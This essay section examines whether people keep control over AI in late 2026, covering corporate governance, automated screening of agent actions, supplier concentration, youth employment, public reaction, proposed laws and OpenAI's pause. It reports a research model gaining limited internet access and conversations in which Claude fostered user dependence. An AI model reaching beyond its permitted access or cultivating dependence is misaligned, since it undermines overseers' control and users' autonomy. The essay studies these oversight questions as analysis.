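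Formal authority has not moved to AI systems. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company sold shares to the public, reports that the company's founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A trust run by people elects the majority of the directors. The company estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, but *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (Soni, 2026) reports that Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the work measured.

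About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time that month. The company screens every action before it happens. It made more than a billion of these screening decisions in the month and blocked about one action in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. People could perhaps review 21,000 cases, but not a billion, so their control depends on whether the screening picks out the right ones.

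### Dependence on a few suppliers

A company that relies on AI also relies on whoever supplies it. The investment firm Menlo Ventures (2025) estimated that three developers received 88% of what businesses spent on language models through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a company's software use a model directly. Its newer estimate, from *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), is 95%. 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, gives the shares:

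| Share of business spending on model APIs | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | 55% |
| OpenAI | 27% | 31% |
| Google | 21% | 9% |
| All three | 88% | 95% |

Menlo Ventures has invested in Anthropic, and other surveys rank the companies differently. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, from a16z, another investment firm, put OpenAI's share of business spending at about 56%. In August 2026, VentureBeat asked companies which platform they mainly used to run agents. Of the 162 that answered, 33% named OpenAI, 24% Google and 11% Anthropic (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). The same three companies still dominate both Menlo's estimate and VentureBeat's survey.

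Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give businesses an alternative. A supplier can stop improving such a model but cannot take back the copies. According to 岳, open models accounted for 19% of the tokens that US businesses used in September 2026, up from 11% a year earlier, although their share of spending fell from 6% to 4%. Both can be true because open models cost about 13 cents per million tokens and closed ones about 70 cents. Spending figures therefore overstate how much businesses depend on the three leaders. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports a faster shift among customers of the software company Databricks, where the open-weight share of tokens rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November.

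Being able to change supplier protects a company against a price rise or a developer's demands, but it does not make the company less dependent on AI. Tarn could replace its agent with one that runs on a downloaded model and still have nobody who knows how to buy vegetables. If many firms moved to the same open model, they could still all make the same mistake at the same time.

### Whether employers still need people

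Employment data roughly indicate how much employers could do without people. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records covering millions of US workers up to June 2026 and found no sign that AI had displaced workers across the whole economy.

Young people fared worse in occupations where AI can do more of the work. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. Their employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, compared with 15% lower a year earlier. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing them, and experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

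The decline was concentrated in jobs that depend on knowledge from books and written procedures. Employment rose among experienced workers whose jobs depend more on knowledge gained through practice. This resembles the early years at Tarn, when the firm still needed its buyers but no longer trained juniors to replace them. If the decline continued, companies could run short of experienced people long before AI could do everything they do.

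Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the whole gap. It shrinks when they account for education, and some of the difference between occupations began before most people used generative AI. The gap is also larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. A policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) cites other researchers who found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain. But Digital Applied (2026), a business guide, cites an Anthropic study that found only a small and statistically insignificant difference in unemployment between workers exposed to AI and those who were not. It also reports that Stanford's AI Index and an International Monetary Fund analysis of Denmark found no rise in overall unemployment.

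Workers as a whole could still do great damage by withholding their labour, unlike in the economy Restrepo describes after AGI. But if AI is behind the gap, young people entering office work have less leverage than they did.

### Whether people notice

Ngo expects people to resist losing power if they notice it, but some seem to like handing decisions over. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgement or lead them to act against their own values. In one pattern, people asked for the exact wording of romantic messages, sent them and came straight back for more. Some later regretted it and wrote things like "it wasn't me".

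Severe cases made up fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. At a rate of one in 2,000, a service with 100 million daily conversations would still have 50,000 severe cases a day. Among conversations on which users had sent feedback, moderate and severe cases appeared to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the kind of user who sends feedback may have changed.

Users gave these conversations higher ratings than average. That is a problem for Ngo's argument, since people are unlikely to resist something they enjoy and do not recognise as a loss. Developers who train models on users' ratings may also reward the behaviour without meaning to. But Sharma and colleagues point out that people may sometimes want to defer to someone else. They also do not count every lost skill as disempowerment. For example, a sailor who can no longer navigate by the stars has lost little if she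 has satellite navigation.

They also expect people to compete against teams of humans and AI before competing against AI alone. A team that works faster could win business from people who work unaided, even if its output reflects its human members' values less well. Every organisation would still have people in it, so the loss of control would be harder to see.

### How voters and governments have reacted

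Many people have noticed AI's advance and object to it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) found that 64% of US adults held that view in October 2026, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But answering a poll requires no sacrifice, so these results do not show what people would give up to slow AI down.

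Votes on data centres are better evidence because they can stop one from being built. On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures in ten states that would restrict data centres. The industry lost nearly all of them, as Political Wire reports in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

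AI needs land and electricity, so these voters withheld something it depends on, which is leverage in Mohseni's sense. But towns can undercut each other, as his electricians do. If a company needs 20 sites and 200 towns would accept one, 40 refusals may raise its costs without reducing what it builds. Capital B reports that the opponents objected to higher electricity bills, water use and air pollution. A company can offer to pay for a town's electricity, but it would be much harder to use money to win over people who objected to losing control of the future.

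Congress could set nationwide rules that companies could not escape by moving elsewhere in the country. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. None had become law by early December. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), Transformer judged that the Democrats' midterm victory had made strong legislation much more likely, although President Trump would still have to sign it.

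Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If AI time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, as METR estimates they have been, they would double five times in that period. A law designed for today's agents would take effect when agents could do tasks about 32 times as long.

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, made a broader request, calling on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks. Such an agreement could address Jedlička's point that governments will take different paths, if the least cautious governments joined. Burnham has indicated that such principles should come before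 a British law on AI, so they are not yet binding.

### Competition and the decision to stop

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

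OpenAI's pause is stronger evidence than closing a café would be, because OpenAI had rivals and a great deal of money at stake. It counts against any claim that competition makes stopping impossible. But the pause lasted only 11 days, and OpenAI decided when to begin and end it. The company also relies on its strongest models to test the new barriers continually. That may be the best way to find weaknesses, but it is the arrangement Mohseni warns about, in which the monitors come from the population they watch.

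A longer pause would be harder for one company to sustain alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will not slow down unless the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to rivals if it does not use AI to build better AI. Tarn's directors thought the same way about Calder. According to Europa Press, Anthropic also states in the filing that it does not expect to be able to let Claude safely build new generations of models without meaningful human supervision, and that it is considering new rules to keep people in charge. Those rules would be hardest to follow if a competitor did not adopt them.

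Money adds to the pressure. Menlo Ventures estimates that businesses were spending on AI at a rate of about $177 billion a year by September 2026, and 岳 gives Menlo's figure for 2025 as $33 billion. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, which it can hardly pay for unless customers keep buying more. Growth may be slowing for ordinary commercial reasons. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, found that AI spending by US businesses that use the payments company Ramp rose by only 1.65% in October, though that pace would still mean growth of about 22% a year.

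### What would count as taking control back

Under the definition of control that Chin and colleagues use, the goals people achieve must not be "a foregone conclusion". A limit on AI does not meet this condition if companies would have kept to it anyway, or if it lasts only until it becomes expensive.

| Response | What it has changed so far | What would show control |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre ballots | Where companies can build | Total computing power stays below a limit that voters or their representatives set |
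| Bills in Congress | Nothing directly | A regulator blocks a model that its developer wants to release, and the developer complies |
| Manchester Compact | Nothing directly | A country slows its own companies down because inspectors found a breach |
| OpenAI's pause | 11 days of training, and stricter containment | An outside body can order a pause, check that it happened and decide when it ends |

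By this standard, most of the reaction in late 2026 is still protest. Protest can still influence governments. Nineteenth-century governments extended the vote partly because they feared what protesters might do next, and politicians who have just watched voters reject data centres have a reason to act. The reaction supports Ngo's view that people will try to keep their power, but it gives much less support to the view that they will succeed, since nobody outside the companies has yet made a leading developer stop something it wanted to continue.

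A company could test its own control more cheaply. Tarn's directors could switch off the agent for one week every year and have people do the buying. They would find out who still knew the growers, how much money the firm lost, and whether it could manage for the two or three years it would take to train new buyers. Tarn would lose some sales each time, and Calder would have little reason to run the same test unless its insurers or the law required it.
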